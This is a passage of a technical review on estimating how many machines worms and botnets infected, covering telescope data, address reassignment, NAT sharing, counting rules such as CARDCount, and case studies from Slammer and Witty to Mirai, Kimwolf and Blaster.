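Hosts infected by Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, probed at very different rates. The worm attacked Microsoft's database software with a single 404-byte packet sent over UDP, which needs no handshake, so a host could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. A Code-Red host, by contrast, spent most of its time waiting for replies. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) measured up to 26,000 probes per second from one Slammer host and estimated an average of about 4,000 per host during early growth. A host on a dial-up modem could send only about 17 per second.

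On a /16, the average wait for the first packet is 2.5 seconds from the fastest of these hosts and 64 minutes from one on a modem. Applying Zou's correction with the average rate of 4,000 probes per second would leave out almost all the unseen modem hosts. A host probing at that rate has a 97% chance of reaching a /16 within a minute, but a modem host sending 17 probes per second has a 1.5% chance. If 1,000 modem hosts are still unseen, about 15 will appear in the next minute, and the formula will give an estimate of only 16 missing hosts.

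The researchers missed other hosts because Slammer's random number generator was faulty. Each copy of the worm repeated a limited cycle of addresses, and some cycles contained none of the addresses the researchers monitored. Over many copies the cycles covered the internet evenly, so the researchers could still estimate the worm's overall probing rate fairly well from packet totals. Their host count was incomplete, so they treated the 74,856 addresses recorded in the first 30 minutes as a lower bound. CAIDA later gave a range of 75,000 to 100,000 computers.

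The growth model offers a rough check. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number infected doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At 4,000 probes per second, that implies about 88,000 vulnerable hosts, well within CAIDA's range. But they also report that each host infected about seven others per minute, which in the model implies a doubling time of 5.9 seconds and 125,000 vulnerable hosts. They put Code-Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, whereas *β* = 0.03 implies 23 minutes. Even for these heavily studied worms, *β* is uncertain enough to change the estimate of *N* by a third or more.

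Slammer's probing rate also varied over time. The worm reached 55 million probes per second in about three minutes, then its own traffic filled the available links. That peak is about 730 probes per second for each of 75,000 hosts, far below the early average of 4,000. Part of the drop may come from the measurement itself. Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, examined data from a /8 telescope at the University of Wisconsin, which peaked at the equivalent of 80 million probes per second worldwide. The telescope was then receiving 1 gigabit per second, a common maximum for a network link, so they concluded that its link had probably cut off the true peak.

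### Reconstructing Witty

Witty began to spread on 19 March 2004 through firewall products made by Internet Security Systems. Like Slammer, it needed only one UDP packet to infect a host. Shannon and Moore's *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (2004) estimated that it infected at most 12,000 hosts. The number of hosts active in any five minutes levelled off after 45 minutes, but the cumulative number of addresses kept rising as hosts changed address. Witty also overwrote parts of the infected hosts' disks, and within 12 hours half of the hosts had stopped sending packets. A correction that assumes no repair would therefore soon have failed.

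Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, found a way to measure each host's probing rate directly, using the worm's random number generator. Witty produced its numbers with the rule

next = (214,013 × current + 2,531,011) mod 2^32

so anyone who knows one number in the sequence can calculate all those before and after it. The reconstruction works as follows:

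1. Each packet uses four numbers in a row. The first halves of two of them form the destination address, the first half of the third sets the destination port, and part of the fourth sets the packet's size.
2. A recorded packet therefore reveals the first 16 bits of the first number, leaving 65,536 possibilities for the rest.
3. The analyst tries them all. In practice, exactly one also produced the visible parts of the second and third numbers.
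4. From there, the analyst runs the generator forward until it matches the next packet recorded from the same host. The number of steps divided by four is the number of packets the host sent in between, including those that never arrived.

Dividing that number by the time between the two packets gives *r*, regardless of how many packets the network lost. As a check, Kumar and colleagues repeated the calculation with records from Wisconsin, and the two telescopes gave similar speeds for all but about 1% of hosts.

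About half of the hosts were sending at 100 megabits per second, or nearly 12,000 packets per second. Shannon and Moore, who had scaled up the number of packets that arrived, put 61% of hosts between 11 and 60 packets per second. Congestion probably explains most of the difference, since a computer can send packets to its local network much faster than a home or office connection can carry them. In the growth model, *r* is the rate at which probes reach the wider internet, so the higher figure would be wrong there, even though it accurately measures what the machines sent.

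The telescope was losing packets too, because its 100-megabit-per-second link was full after about 800 seconds. Kumar and colleagues calculated that it then lost about 30% of the traffic even from the best-connected hosts. Wei and Mirkovic developed a simpler correction that needs no knowledge of the worm's code. They used the rates of hosts recorded in the first 400 seconds as a baseline and attributed later drops in those rates to congestion. This raised the estimated total from 3 million to 10 million probes per second, but the number of infected hosts only from 11,326 to 11,516. The host count changed little because a single packet is enough to reveal a host, even if congestion drops most of its packets.

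Kumar and colleagues also used the generator to recover details that telescopes cannot normally record. After every 20,000 packets, Witty tried to write to a randomly chosen disk. If the disk existed, the worm restarted its generator from the number of milliseconds since the computer had booted. From these restarts, they worked out when 784 hosts had last booted and how many disks 100 of them had. They could also list the packets a host had sent and often identify which host had infected another. One source did not follow the generator's sequence, and they concluded that the attacker had launched the worm from that machine.

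Kumar and colleagues also found that Witty could never generate about 10% of all IPv4 addresses. A vulnerable host at one of those addresses was normally safe, so the number infected understates the number vulnerable by about a tenth. Yet 404 of the 12,451 infected addresses were among these, and some appeared within seconds. Shannon and Moore had counted 110 infected hosts in the first ten seconds, far too many for random probing to explain. Kumar and colleagues found that most of the early victims were at one American military installation and concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets there.

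Errata Security (2014) offered another explanation. Some of the vulnerable products were sensors that inspected all traffic to a large block of addresses, so a probe to any address in the block could infect them. Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected this because many early victims began sending before any probe had reached their own /16. But according to Errata Security, the army managed its sensors through one address range while the sensors monitored networks elsewhere. If so, checking the victims' own /16s would not detect the probes that infected them.

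Errata Security also had direct evidence from leftover memory in the worm's packets. The attacker's original packets were shorter than the worm's, so each host the attacker infected directly filled the gap with whatever was in its memory, and the hosts it infected passed those bytes on. A list of a hundred targets should have produced about a hundred different sets of leftover bytes, but there were only two. This makes the sensor explanation more convincing. It also means the growth model, which gives every vulnerable host the same chance of infection, could not have described Witty's first seconds.

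Few other outbreaks allow this kind of reconstruction, because it requires a copy of the worm's code, a simple random number generator, and packets that expose enough of the generator's output. Wei and Mirkovic add that heavy packet loss or a telescope failure can make the results inaccurate. Kumar and colleagues were more hopeful, because worm authors have little reason to use a complicated generator. Of the ten flooding tools they examined, six used simple generators and four used none. But they acknowledged that a cryptographic generator would make the method much harder to apply, that the analysis took a great deal of work, and that their specific techniques might not work on other worms.

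## Converting address counts into machine counts

Code-Red became active again in August 2001, and between 2 and 16 August Moore and colleagues recorded probes from two million IP addresses. Yet no more than 143,000 of those addresses were active in any ten-minute period, and the 19 July outbreak had reached only 359,000 addresses.

To find out why, they examined the infected addresses by subnet (a block of neighbouring addresses). For each subnet, they compared the number of addresses that sent probes at any time in the two weeks with the largest number that did so within a single two-hour period. The two numbers are equal if infected hosts keep their addresses and stay online, and in one group of subnets they were. In a much larger group, the total was many times the peak (up to fifteen), as if a few infected hosts kept moving from one address to another. The researchers named this the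 DHCP effect and concluded that address counts do not accurately measure a worm's spread over more than 24 hours.

The same pattern would appear if different machines in a subnet caught the worm one after another. That probably happened in some subnets, but the July count suggests that far too few machines were vulnerable to account for two million addresses. The 143,000 is too low, because many of the infected machines seem to have been office desktops. Their numbers rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, so machines in Korea and the United States were rarely all on at the same time. The true number was somewhere between the two figures, and Code-Red's probes contained no identifier that could narrow the range.

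### Torpig's built-in identifiers

Torpig's bots did send an identifier, which allowed the ten-day comparison of bots and addresses that ENISA's experts cited. The researchers had taken over the botnet in January 2009 by registering domain names that it was about to use for its control servers. Each bot computed its identifier from the model and serial number of its hard disk, so the identifier survived reboots and changes of address. The identifier was not quite unique, and in 2,079 cases the same one arrived with conflicting details, so the researchers also compared each bot's operating system, language setting and version of Torpig. After removing 114 apparent researchers and curious visitors, they counted 182,800 bots, against 1,247,642 addresses.

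Over shorter periods the error was much smaller. In an average hour the number of bots was 1.3% below the number of addresses, because each bot made contact every 20 minutes and few changed address in between. Over a day, the address count was too high by 36.5%. New addresses appeared at about 4,690 an hour throughout the ten days, but three-quarters of the new bots had appeared within the first 48 hours. Anyone who counted only addresses might have concluded that the botnet was growing steadily.

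Address reassignment also changed the ranking of countries. Italy had the most addresses (383,000), followed by Germany (326,000) and the United States (158,000). The United States had the most bots (54,600), followed by Italy (46,500) and Germany (24,400). German bots used an average of 13.35 addresses each and American bots 2.9, so no single correction factor would have worked for both countries.

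### Counting rules

Few botnets have such durable identifiers. Bots in Hajime, a peer-to-peer botnet of home devices, often change identifiers when they reboot. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) reports 2.1 million Hajime identifiers over eight months, but only 882,000 addresses. In another botnet, Mozi, several bots can share an identifier, so counting identifiers underestimates the number of bots.

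*How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reviews 14 studies of botnet size, most of which counted unique addresses in a fixed period, most often 24 hours. The paper compares that rule with two others and with its own new method, CARDCount.

| Rule | What it counts | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| BinCount | Unique addresses in a fixed period | Too high over long periods, because hosts change address. Over short periods it misses hosts that are offline |
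| MaxCount | The largest number of addresses active at one moment | Too low, because some hosts are never online together |
| MaxCount by network | Each network's own maximum, added together | Too low, but less affected by time zones |
| CARDCount | Unique addresses, scaled down by how long each network's addresses last | Too low if hosts are infected only briefly, too high if the assumed durations are too long |

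The two MaxCount rules need a definition of "active", since even a busy bot is silent between packets. An address counts as active between two packets if the gap is shorter than a set limit. For Hajime, Böck and colleagues set the limit at 160 minutes, ten times the interval at which their data source surveyed the botnet. The rule that is applied to each network separately allows for peaks at different times of day, such as an afternoon peak in Brazil and another in Japan twelve hours earlier.

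In the eight months of data on Hajime and Mozi, the choice of counting rule moderately changed the daily figures. Hajime averaged 17,868 a day by unique addresses and 14,303 by the network-by-network maximum, while Mozi averaged 20,672 and 17,125. The choice of counting period mattered far more, since Hajime's eight-month address total was 49 times its daily average.

### The CARDCount formula

CARDCount uses the fact that many providers reassign addresses on a regular schedule. Suppose a host gets a new address every *d* days and a log covers *T* days.

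1. An address can appear in the log only if the host held it during those *T* days. The host must therefore have received it no earlier than *d* days before the log began, and no later than the log's end.
2. These two limits are *d* + *T* days apart.
3. The host receives one address every *d* days, so it receives (*d* + *T*)/*d* addresses in that span, on average.
4. If the log contains *A* addresses, the number of hosts is therefore

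hosts = *A* × *d* / (*d* + *T*)

With daily reassignment and a seven-day log, each host accounts for eight addresses, so 800 addresses mean about 100 hosts. Dividing by seven would give 114, which is too high because it leaves out the address each host already had when the log began. Böck and colleagues derive the same formula differently, by calculating that an address overlaps the log for *dT*/(*d* + *T*) days on average, or 7/8 of a day in this example.

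Torpig offers a rough check. In 2018 Deutsche Telekom kept two-thirds of its addresses assigned for 24 hours. If German providers did much the same in 2009, the formula gives 11 addresses per host over ten days, reasonably close to the 13.35 the researchers found. Some hosts changed address far more often than daily, and one used 694 addresses in the ten days.

Durations vary within most networks. CARDCount samples each network's recorded durations, calculates *d*/(*d* + *T*) for each sampled duration, and multiplies the average by the number of addresses seen in that network. It then adds up the estimates for all the networks.

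The sample needs to resemble the addresses in the log. Suppose a network has 50 infected hosts that change address daily and 50 that change every 30 days. A week's log will contain about 400 addresses from the first group and 62 from the second. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 50 + 50 = 100 hosts. But a year's record of the same network contains 365 one-day assignments for each host in the first group and 12 thirty-day assignments for each host in the second. Averaging over that record gives too much weight to the short assignments and lowers the estimate to 68.

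CARDCount also produces a 95% confidence interval, based on how much address durations vary within each network. The interval accounts for the chance that the addresses in a log lasted longer or shorter than usual, but not for bots that come and go or for incorrect duration data. If every address in a network lasted exactly one day, the interval would have zero width, even if the estimate was wrong for other reasons.

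### Tests on a known population

Böck and colleagues tested the four rules on RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers plug into their home or office connections. Each device has a permanent identifier and reports its public address every hour, so the researchers knew the number of devices and every address each had used. They used data from 2018 and kept only networks with at least 20 devices.

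They then repeated the test with gaps in the data, to imitate a botnet whose members are often offline or unobserved. For each hour, they gave each device a 30% chance of appearing in the log. The table shows each estimate divided by the true number, so 1.00 means the estimate was exact.

| Rule | 1 day | 7 days | 28 days | 1 day, with gaps | 7 days, with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinCount | 1.14 | 2.06 | 5.12 | 1.10 | 1.98 |
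| MaxCount | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| MaxCount by network | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| CARDCount | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

When the log was complete, the network-by-network maximum did best, since these devices are nearly always on. When the log had gaps, both maximum rules missed more than half of the devices. CARDCount's estimate hardly changed, because each address has to appear in the log only once. An address held for 24 hours has a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.7^24) of appearing at least once, and even one held for four hours has a 76% chance.

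The test was easier for CARDCount than a real botnet would be, because the gaps fell at random from hour to hour and every device remained part of the population. In a real botnet, infections end and new ones replace them. Böck and colleagues describe an extreme case in which seven hosts are infected on seven different days, each for one day and with one address. If addresses were reassigned daily, CARDCount would report about one host, whereas a simple count of addresses would correctly give seven. Over a long period, CARDCount's estimate is therefore closer to the average number of hosts infected at once than to the number ever infected. Even in the test with random gaps, the true number sometimes fell outside the confidence interval.

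Changing the assumed durations by two hours in either direction had little effect on the estimates. But adding 24 hours, which doubled the duration in many networks, or subtracting 12 hours moved the estimates outside the original confidence interval.

### Hajime and Mirai

The researchers next applied the rules to 28 days of Hajime data from February and March 2018 and to Mirai data from February 2018, recorded by a telescope of 65,000 addresses.

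| Rule | Hajime, 1 day (average) | Hajime, 28 days | Mirai, 1 day (average) | Mirai, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BinCount | 4,592 | 33,496 | 3,387 | 37,389 |
| MaxCount | 2,974 | 3,169 | 1,700 | 2,335 |
| MaxCount by network | 3,096 | 3,521 | 1,837 | 2,673 |
| CARDCount | 4,108 | 7,269 | 2,980 | 8,654 |

Their abstract describes CARDCount as 51.6% more accurate than the best earlier method for Hajime and 69.1% more accurate for Mirai. These percentages are the gaps between CARDCount's 28-day estimates and the network-by-network maximum. Because the true sizes are unknown, they measure accuracy only if CARDCount's estimates are correct. The Atlas test makes it likely that the maximum is much too low, but CARDCount may also be too low, since most Mirai infections last only a few hours. Leaving aside address sharing, the Mirai data support a range of roughly 8,700 to 37,000 hosts infected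 at some point in the 28 days.

These figures also cover only a small part of each botnet. Only 36 of the 2,412 networks with Hajime infections had enough Atlas devices, and they held 1.5% of the botnet's addresses. For Mirai the share was 3.9%. Most of the networks with good data are home internet providers in Europe and North America, so their ratio of addresses to hosts doesn't generalize well to the rest of the world. Böck and colleagues recommend using the network-by-network maximum where durations are unknown, and publishing it with the address count and CARDCount's estimate when in doubt.

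Traffic from infected hosts can supply some of the missing durations, and Griffioen and Doerr (2020) used it to measure address reassignment in *Quantifying Autonomous System IP Churn using Attack Traffic of Botnets*. If a bot with a stable identifier uses three addresses in a row, it held the second for at least the time between its first and last appearances there, and at most the time between its last appearance at the first address and its first appearance at the third. Böck and colleagues used this calculation to check the Atlas durations and found average differences of 8.6 hours for Hajime and 16 hours for Mirai. The method is biased towards short durations, because it can only measure a host that stays infected through two changes of address.

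### Infected machines that share an address

Address counts underestimate the number of infected machines when several machines share an address. The Torpig researchers found that 79% of the bots reported private addresses as their own, which showed that they were behind a NAT, proxy or similar device. Most were the only bot at their public address, but one group of 9,336 bots shared 2,753 public addresses, an average of 3.4 bots per address.

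How much sharing matters depends on how common the infection is. If an average of *m* infected hosts sit behind each shared address, and infections strike independently, then the addresses that appear in a log have on average

*m* / (1 − e^(−*m*))

infected hosts each, because addresses with none never appear. Suppose that 1,000 hosts share each address. If one host in 10,000 is infected, *m* is 0.1 and each recorded address represents 1.05 infected hosts, so sharing barely affects the count. At one in 1,000 the figure is 1.6, and at one in 100 it is 10. Multiplying an address count by the number of subscribers per address would be badly wrong in all three cases. Infections can also cluster, for example if a provider gives all its customers the same vulnerable router.

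Carrier-grade NAT can also inflate a count. Some of these systems choose a new public address for each connection, so one bot that probes many targets can appear at many addresses within minutes. Böck and colleagues found Mirai bots that had used at least three addresses for less than ten minutes each. They removed every /24 where this happened, which cut their list from 40,609 addresses to 37,389. CARDCount cannot correct for such bots because it relies on durations from ordinary home connections.

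### Evidence of sharing

Bot identifiers that alternate at one address are the most useful evidence for counting infections. If identifier A appears, then B, then A again, two bots were almost certainly using the address at once, since reassignment would rarely give the address back to A. By this test, 9.5% of Hajime's 2.25 million addresses had at least two bots at the same time, and two-thirds of the affected networks contained such addresses.

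Without identifiers, analysts have tried to use the traffic itself. In 2001 Moore and colleagues looked for addresses that sent Code-Red probes unusually fast, as several infected hosts behind one NAT would. Computers and connections varied so much in speed that only the most blatant cases stood out.

Other evidence shows that an address is shared, but not how many of the hosts behind it are infected:

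- **Routes.** A traceroute from inside a home may pass through a range of addresses reserved for carrier-grade NAT before it reaches the public internet. Giotsas and Fayed looked for this pattern in traceroutes from more than 9,000 Atlas devices.
- **Names.** Some providers put "cgnat" or a similar label in the DNS names of their shared addresses, though these records can be out of date.
- **Variety of software.** Browsers and apps send a short description of themselves, called a User-Agent string, with each web request. *Beyond Counting* used the number of different strings to compare how many hosts were active in different address blocks. The result is only relative, because one host can send several strings and identical phones can send the same one.

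Giotsas and Fayed used the first two kinds of evidence to label over 200,000 carrier-grade NAT addresses, then trained a classifier to identify others from their web traffic. It was 98% accurate on labelled addresses not used in training. That figure may not hold for providers whose networks leave neither kind of evidence, because few of their addresses would have been labelled.

Hsu and colleagues, who identified heavily shared addresses by their smooth daily traffic, found that sharing is increasing. Such addresses sent 36% of the IPv4 requests in their logs in January 2024 and 45% in October 2025. In July 2025 they accounted for about half of the traffic from internet providers in Asia, Africa and South America, but 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. Address counts will therefore tend to understate infections in Asia, Africa and South America relative to North America and Europe.

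The method's figures for traffic are more reliable than its figures for addresses. In a test on two large blocks where each subscriber has a separate address, it still flagged up to 2% of the addresses as shared. Some of those may have been shared, by a business or a public Wi-Fi network. But the method flagged only 1.6% of active addresses worldwide, so false matches could make up a large part of that figure. They would hardly affect the share of traffic, because a single household sends so little.

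Providers know which of their addresses are shared, and a technical standard published in May 2026 gives them a way to report it. Hsu and colleagues were unsure how many providers would report it.

IPv6 removes most of the need for devices to share addresses, but each device's address changes more often. In *Third-Party Assessment of Mobile Performance in the 5G Era* (2025), only 748 of 497,191 IPv6 addresses on phones, or 0.15%, were unchanged after 24 hours. Devices change the last part of their addresses to protect their owners' privacy. Counting /64 blocks instead of full addresses avoids much of the problem, although one large American provider appears to put many mobile subscribers in the same /64.

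### Kimwolf

Both errors affect the published size of Kimwolf, a botnet of mainly Android television boxes. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* (2025) reports that 2.7 million addresses contacted a captured control domain over three days in December 2025, with daily counts of 1.36 million, 1.83 million and 1.5 million. XLab warned that the number of addresses was not the number of devices, but it still estimated that more than 1.8 million devices were infected and called that estimate conservative.

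The CARDCount formula suggests a lower figure for the devices that XLab could see. If the same hosts report every day, each extra day of logging adds the same number of new addresses. An average day had 1.56 million addresses and all three days together had 2.7 million, so each extra day added about 570,000. Subtracting that from the one-day figure removes the addresses that hosts acquired during the day and leaves about one million hosts. This estimate is rough because the set of hosts changed. On the second day other control servers went offline, and many more bots contacted XLab's instead.

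The total could still be above 1.8 million. Some versions of Kimwolf used control servers that XLab had not taken over, and many boxes were probably switched off at any given time. Brazil and India had the most infections, and address sharing is common in South America and Asia, so some addresses may have represented several boxes. But XLab had not measured how many boxes it missed for these reasons, so 1.8 million is a plausible estimate rather than a lower limit.

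## Checking a count against independent sources

A second list of infected addresses, collected in a different way, can show how many hosts the first list missed. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish and birds, and call it capture-recapture. If the first list has *n*₁ addresses, the second has *n*₂, and *m* addresses are on both, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a telescope records 200,000 infected addresses, and a company under attack logs 100,000, of which 80,000 are also on the telescope's list. The telescope therefore recorded 80% of the addresses that attacked the company. If it also recorded 80% of all infected addresses, there are 250,000 in total.

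The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to miss the same hosts. For example, if another 500,000 bots neither probed the telescope nor joined the attack, the estimate would still be 250,000. Address reassignment makes the estimate too high, because a host that changes address between the two recordings looks like two machines, which shrinks the overlap. A good second source therefore covers the same hours as the first but detects hosts through a different behaviour.

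### What other sources record

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkhole | Bots that contact a control address held by defenders | Bots that use other control addresses |
| Crawl of a peer-to-peer botnet | Bots that answer the crawler, and the neighbours they list | Bots that cannot be reached and that no neighbour lists |
| Monitoring of a control server | The botmaster's orders, and sometimes the members | Members, if the server hides them |
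| Attack victim's log | Addresses that took part in one attack | Bots the botmaster did not use |
| Software on the infected machine | Infections on machines that run the software | Machines that never run it |

Sinkholes are the most common of these sources, according to Threatpost's summary of Jose Nazario's talk on counting bots. Nazario, of the security company Arbor Networks, warned that sinkholes can miss bots even when defenders control the right domain. An internet provider may redirect its customers' bots to its own sinkhole, or block the domain because it is on a blacklist.

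A sinkhole's count can also fall sharply while the machines stay infected. XLab recorded 1.83 million Kimwolf addresses on 4 December 2025, but only about 200,000 after the operators replaced their control servers.

To crawl a peer-to-peer botnet, researchers start with a few known bots, ask each for its list of neighbours, contact those neighbours and repeat until they find no new bots. They must know the botnet's protocol, and Nazario noted that strong cryptography easily defeats the method. NATs drop the crawler's unsolicited requests, so researchers see some bots only in their neighbours' lists, which may be out of date.

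Monitoring a control server shows what a botnet does more reliably than how big it is, and even the number of attack commands depends on how they are counted. XLab counted 1.7 billion commands from Kimwolf in three days of November 2025, but U.S. court documents put the botnet's total number of commands at more than 25,000, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). XLab's figure came from a burst of attacks on huge numbers of addresses, so the counts may differ because XLab counted a command once for each target and the court documents counted it only once.

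Unlike outside observers, internet providers know which customer held an address at a given time, and they can often see customers' DNS lookups. According to Network Computing, an industry group planned in 2012 to publish quarterly infection totals from providers' own figures.

Internet providers detect bots in different ways, so their figures need a common scale. An article on CircleID (2012) suggests using sinkholes to calibrate them. Suppose a sinkhole records 5,000 of a provider's customers as members of one botnet, while the provider's DNS system flags only 1,000 of them. The provider could then multiply its DNS counts for other botnets by five. This works only if the DNS system detects the same share of bots in each botnet. It would fail for Kimwolf, which sends encrypted lookups to public DNS services and so bypasses the provider's DNS servers.

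### Mirai from several sides

Antonakakis and colleagues combined most of these sources in their study of Mirai. They used a telescope to measure the botnet's size, active scans to identify infected devices, honeypots and DNS records to separate competing operators, and victims' logs to check the telescope's results.

Merit's telescope, which then monitored 4.7 million addresses, recorded traffic from July 2016 to February 2017. In that time, 55.4 million addresses sent probes with Mirai's signature. To limit the effect of address reassignment, the researchers counted only the addresses that were scanning at the start of each hour. An address qualified if it was sending an estimated five or more probes per second across the internet, and the researchers dropped it after 20 minutes without a probe.

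These rules suit a telescope of this size. Mirai's original code skips 340 million addresses, so about one probe in 840 reaches the telescope. A bot that sends five probes per second will reach the telescope about seven times in 20 minutes, with less than a 0.1% chance of missing it entirely. The rules also limit double counting. A host that changes address once a day is counted at both addresses for at most 20 of the day's 1,440 minutes, which adds no more than 1.4% to the count.

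The speed threshold could cause a larger error in the other direction. Most bots scanned at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, or about six minimum-size SYN packets per second. Since so many were close to the threshold, slower ones may have fallen below it. Bots also interrupted their scanning to guess passwords and carry out attacks.

Mirai's first bots appeared at 04:37 UTC on 1 August 2016. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning, within ten minutes 11,000 were, and within 20 hours the worm had infected 64,500. Antonakakis and colleagues measured an early doubling time of 76 minutes. At that rate the worm would have needed 12 hours to grow from one host to 834, so it must have started from more than one. A single address had scanned the internet for two hours earlier that morning, and its operator probably used the results to infect the first devices.

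The botnet settled at 200,000 to 300,000 infections in September. On 26 November a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers, and the count briefly reached 600,000 before falling to about 100,000 by late February 2017. The total number of addresses seen over seven months was 92 times the highest hourly count.

The growth model from the Code-Red studies gives a much less certain estimate. With a doubling time of 76 minutes and six probes per second, it implies about 100,000 vulnerable devices, fewer than half the number infected in September. But the model assumes that every probe to a vulnerable device succeeds. Mirai tried ten random passwords from a list of 62 each time it found a device, so it had a 16% chance of trying any particular one. Allowing for that raises the estimate to about 620,000. Mirai's bots reported each working password to a server, and a separate program then installed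 the worm, so that program could also have limited the botnet's growth.

### Matching infected addresses to devices

The telescope could not show what kinds of devices were infected, so the researchers looked up the infected addresses in 136 Censys scans covering five protocols. A scan often took more than a day, and addresses could be reassigned in that time. To limit the resulting errors, the researchers used a banner only if Censys had collected it within 20 minutes of Mirai activity at the same address. This left 1.8 million banners from 1.2 million addresses, about 2% of the addresses that had sent Mirai probes.

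A second problem was that Censys scanned different protocols on different days, so the researchers could not safely combine a device's web banner with its Telnet banner to identify it. They could work out the device type, maker or model from only 31.5% of the banners. The share ranged from 79.4% for encrypted web pages to 5.5% for SSH.

The mix of devices also depended heavily on the protocol. Cameras and video recorders accounted for 36.8% of the encrypted web banners and routers for 6.3%. Among banners from FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, routers made up 49.5% and cameras and recorders only 0.4%. Neither set is a random sample of the botnet, because Mirai closed some services and many devices never ran the others. The researchers reported separate proportions for each protocol and did not convert them into numbers of infected cameras or routers. Still, the scans show that routers were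 a substantial part of the botnet, which early press reports had described as mostly cameras and recorders.

### Honeypots and DNS records

The researchers' honeypots logged 80,000 connection attempts from 54,000 addresses and collected 141 distinct Mirai programs. The network company Akamai and VirusTotal, a public malware collection, supplied hundreds more. The researchers extracted 67 control domains from these programs and used the domains to distinguish the botnets that different operators ran.

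"Understanding the Mirai Botnet" compares the botnets' sizes by counting lookups of their command-and-control domains at one large American internet provider. The busiest group of domains received 61,440 lookups in a day, and the group behind the original Mirai received 58,335. One bot can make several lookups, so these figures are not counts of bots. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of infections, while the United States was not among the top ten countries, so an operator whose bots were mostly in South America could look small in these records. The paper treats the figures as only a hint of relative size.

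### Attack logs as a check on the telescope

Three companies that had defended against attacks in 2016 compared their logs with the telescope's list of Mirai addresses, either themselves or through the researchers.

| Source of log | Date of attack | Attacking addresses | Also on the telescope's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai | 21 September | 12,847 | 96.4% |
| Google | 25 September | 158,839 | 96.4% |
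| Dyn | 21 October | 107,464 | 70.8% |

Google's log provides the best check on the botnet's size. It covers a single minute, too short for address reassignment to inflate the count much, and it records a flood of web requests, which attackers cannot normally send from forged addresses. The telescope had also seen 96.4% of the logged addresses, so about 153,000 infected addresses attacked within that minute. This fits well with the telescope's estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 infections, since a botmaster need not use every bot. The overlap also suggests that the telescope missed few of the bots that took part in attacks. By the capture-recapture formula, correcting for the missing 3.6% would raise the telescope's count by only about 4%.

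Antonakakis and colleagues warned that address reassignment might have inflated the overlap, because an address used in an attack could later belong to a device infected with Mirai. The formula also cannot reveal bots that neither scanned nor attacked.

The lower figure for Dyn, a DNS company, could mean that other botnets joined the attack, as the researchers suggested. But the attack consisted largely of SYN floods, which can carry forged source addresses, so some of the 31,000 unmatched addresses may not have belonged to attackers.

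### Blaster's missing millions

Estimates disagreed much more for Blaster, a worm that began infecting Windows computers on 11 August 2003. Nazario recalled that Arbor had estimated 800,000 infected computers, while Microsoft later reported 8 million. Daily counts of source addresses were far lower, peaking at 106,000 on a /8 telescope and 208,000 at DShield, which pools firewall logs from tens of thousands of devices.

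Microsoft's figure came from a removal tool released in January 2004. By April its update service had found the worm on more than 16 million systems and offered them the tool, which about 8 million had used, according to HITB's *MSBlast epidemic far larger than believed* (2004), a summary of a CNET News.com report. The 16 million could include the same computer more than once if its owner declined the offer and came back later. Microsoft thought the true number was nearer to 16 million than 8 million, but it had recorded only how often people used the tool, not on which computers.

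Repeat counting probably does not explain the gap. A later Microsoft tool made 16 million removals on 5.7 million computers, or 2.8 per computer, according to Microsoft's *Antimalware Team Releases MSRT White Paper*. Dividing 8 million by 2.8 would still leave about 2.9 million computers, more than three times Arbor's estimate. That correction is probably too large, because the later tool removed many kinds of malware, and the Blaster tool also installed a patch that prevented reinfection.

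Another possible explanation is the way Blaster chose its targets. It picked a starting address and then tried addresses in numerical order. The starting address was random 60% of the time and otherwise near the host's own. At ten addresses per second, a host would cover 864,000 addresses in a day, about 5% of a /8. If it picked one starting address a day, it would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of reaching a particular /8 from a random start.

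DShield's count is evidence that this does not explain the whole gap. Its sensors were scattered across the internet. If there were 20,000 of them, evenly spaced, a host that tried 864,000 addresses in a row would probe about four. DShield should therefore have recorded most of the hosts probing outside their own networks, yet its count was only twice the telescope's. The telescope must have received probes from far more than 1 host in 400, perhaps because infected computers often restarted and drew new starting points, or because Blaster's poor random number generator favoured some ranges.

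The periods also differ. The outside counts cover single days in August 2003, while Microsoft's covers three months in 2004 and excludes computers that their owners had already cleaned. Turnover among infected computers could therefore explain part of the gap. But the telescope recorded only about 200,000 addresses over two months in 2004, including duplicates from address reassignment, so recording for longer would probably not have been enough to bring the count into the millions.

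Most of the missing computers were probably behind firewalls, NATs or providers' filters that stopped the worm's probes from leaving. The telescope's count hardly changed in January 2004, though it should have fallen sharply if millions of the computers that Microsoft cleaned had been probing the open internet. Neither the telescope nor DShield recorded any infected hosts in nearly 95% of the networks on the internet at the time. Some of those networks may simply have had no infections, so this figure does not measure how many hosts the filters hid.

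The removal tool also missed some computers, since it could count only those that connected to Microsoft's update service. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reported that in December 2005 the tool was still removing 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, and that Microsoft feared thousands of computers would never be fully cleaned.

### Botnets that enter through the supply chain or a proxy

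Some recent botnets send few or no random probes, so even a large telescope can miss nearly all of their members. BADBOX 2.0, for example, came preinstalled on many cheap Android devices. The security company HUMAN estimated in March 2025 that it had infected more than a million devices. In July, Google sued its operators and put the total at more than 10 million. The tenfold difference could be due to growth, better detection or a broader definition, and the two totals alone are not enough to tell which.

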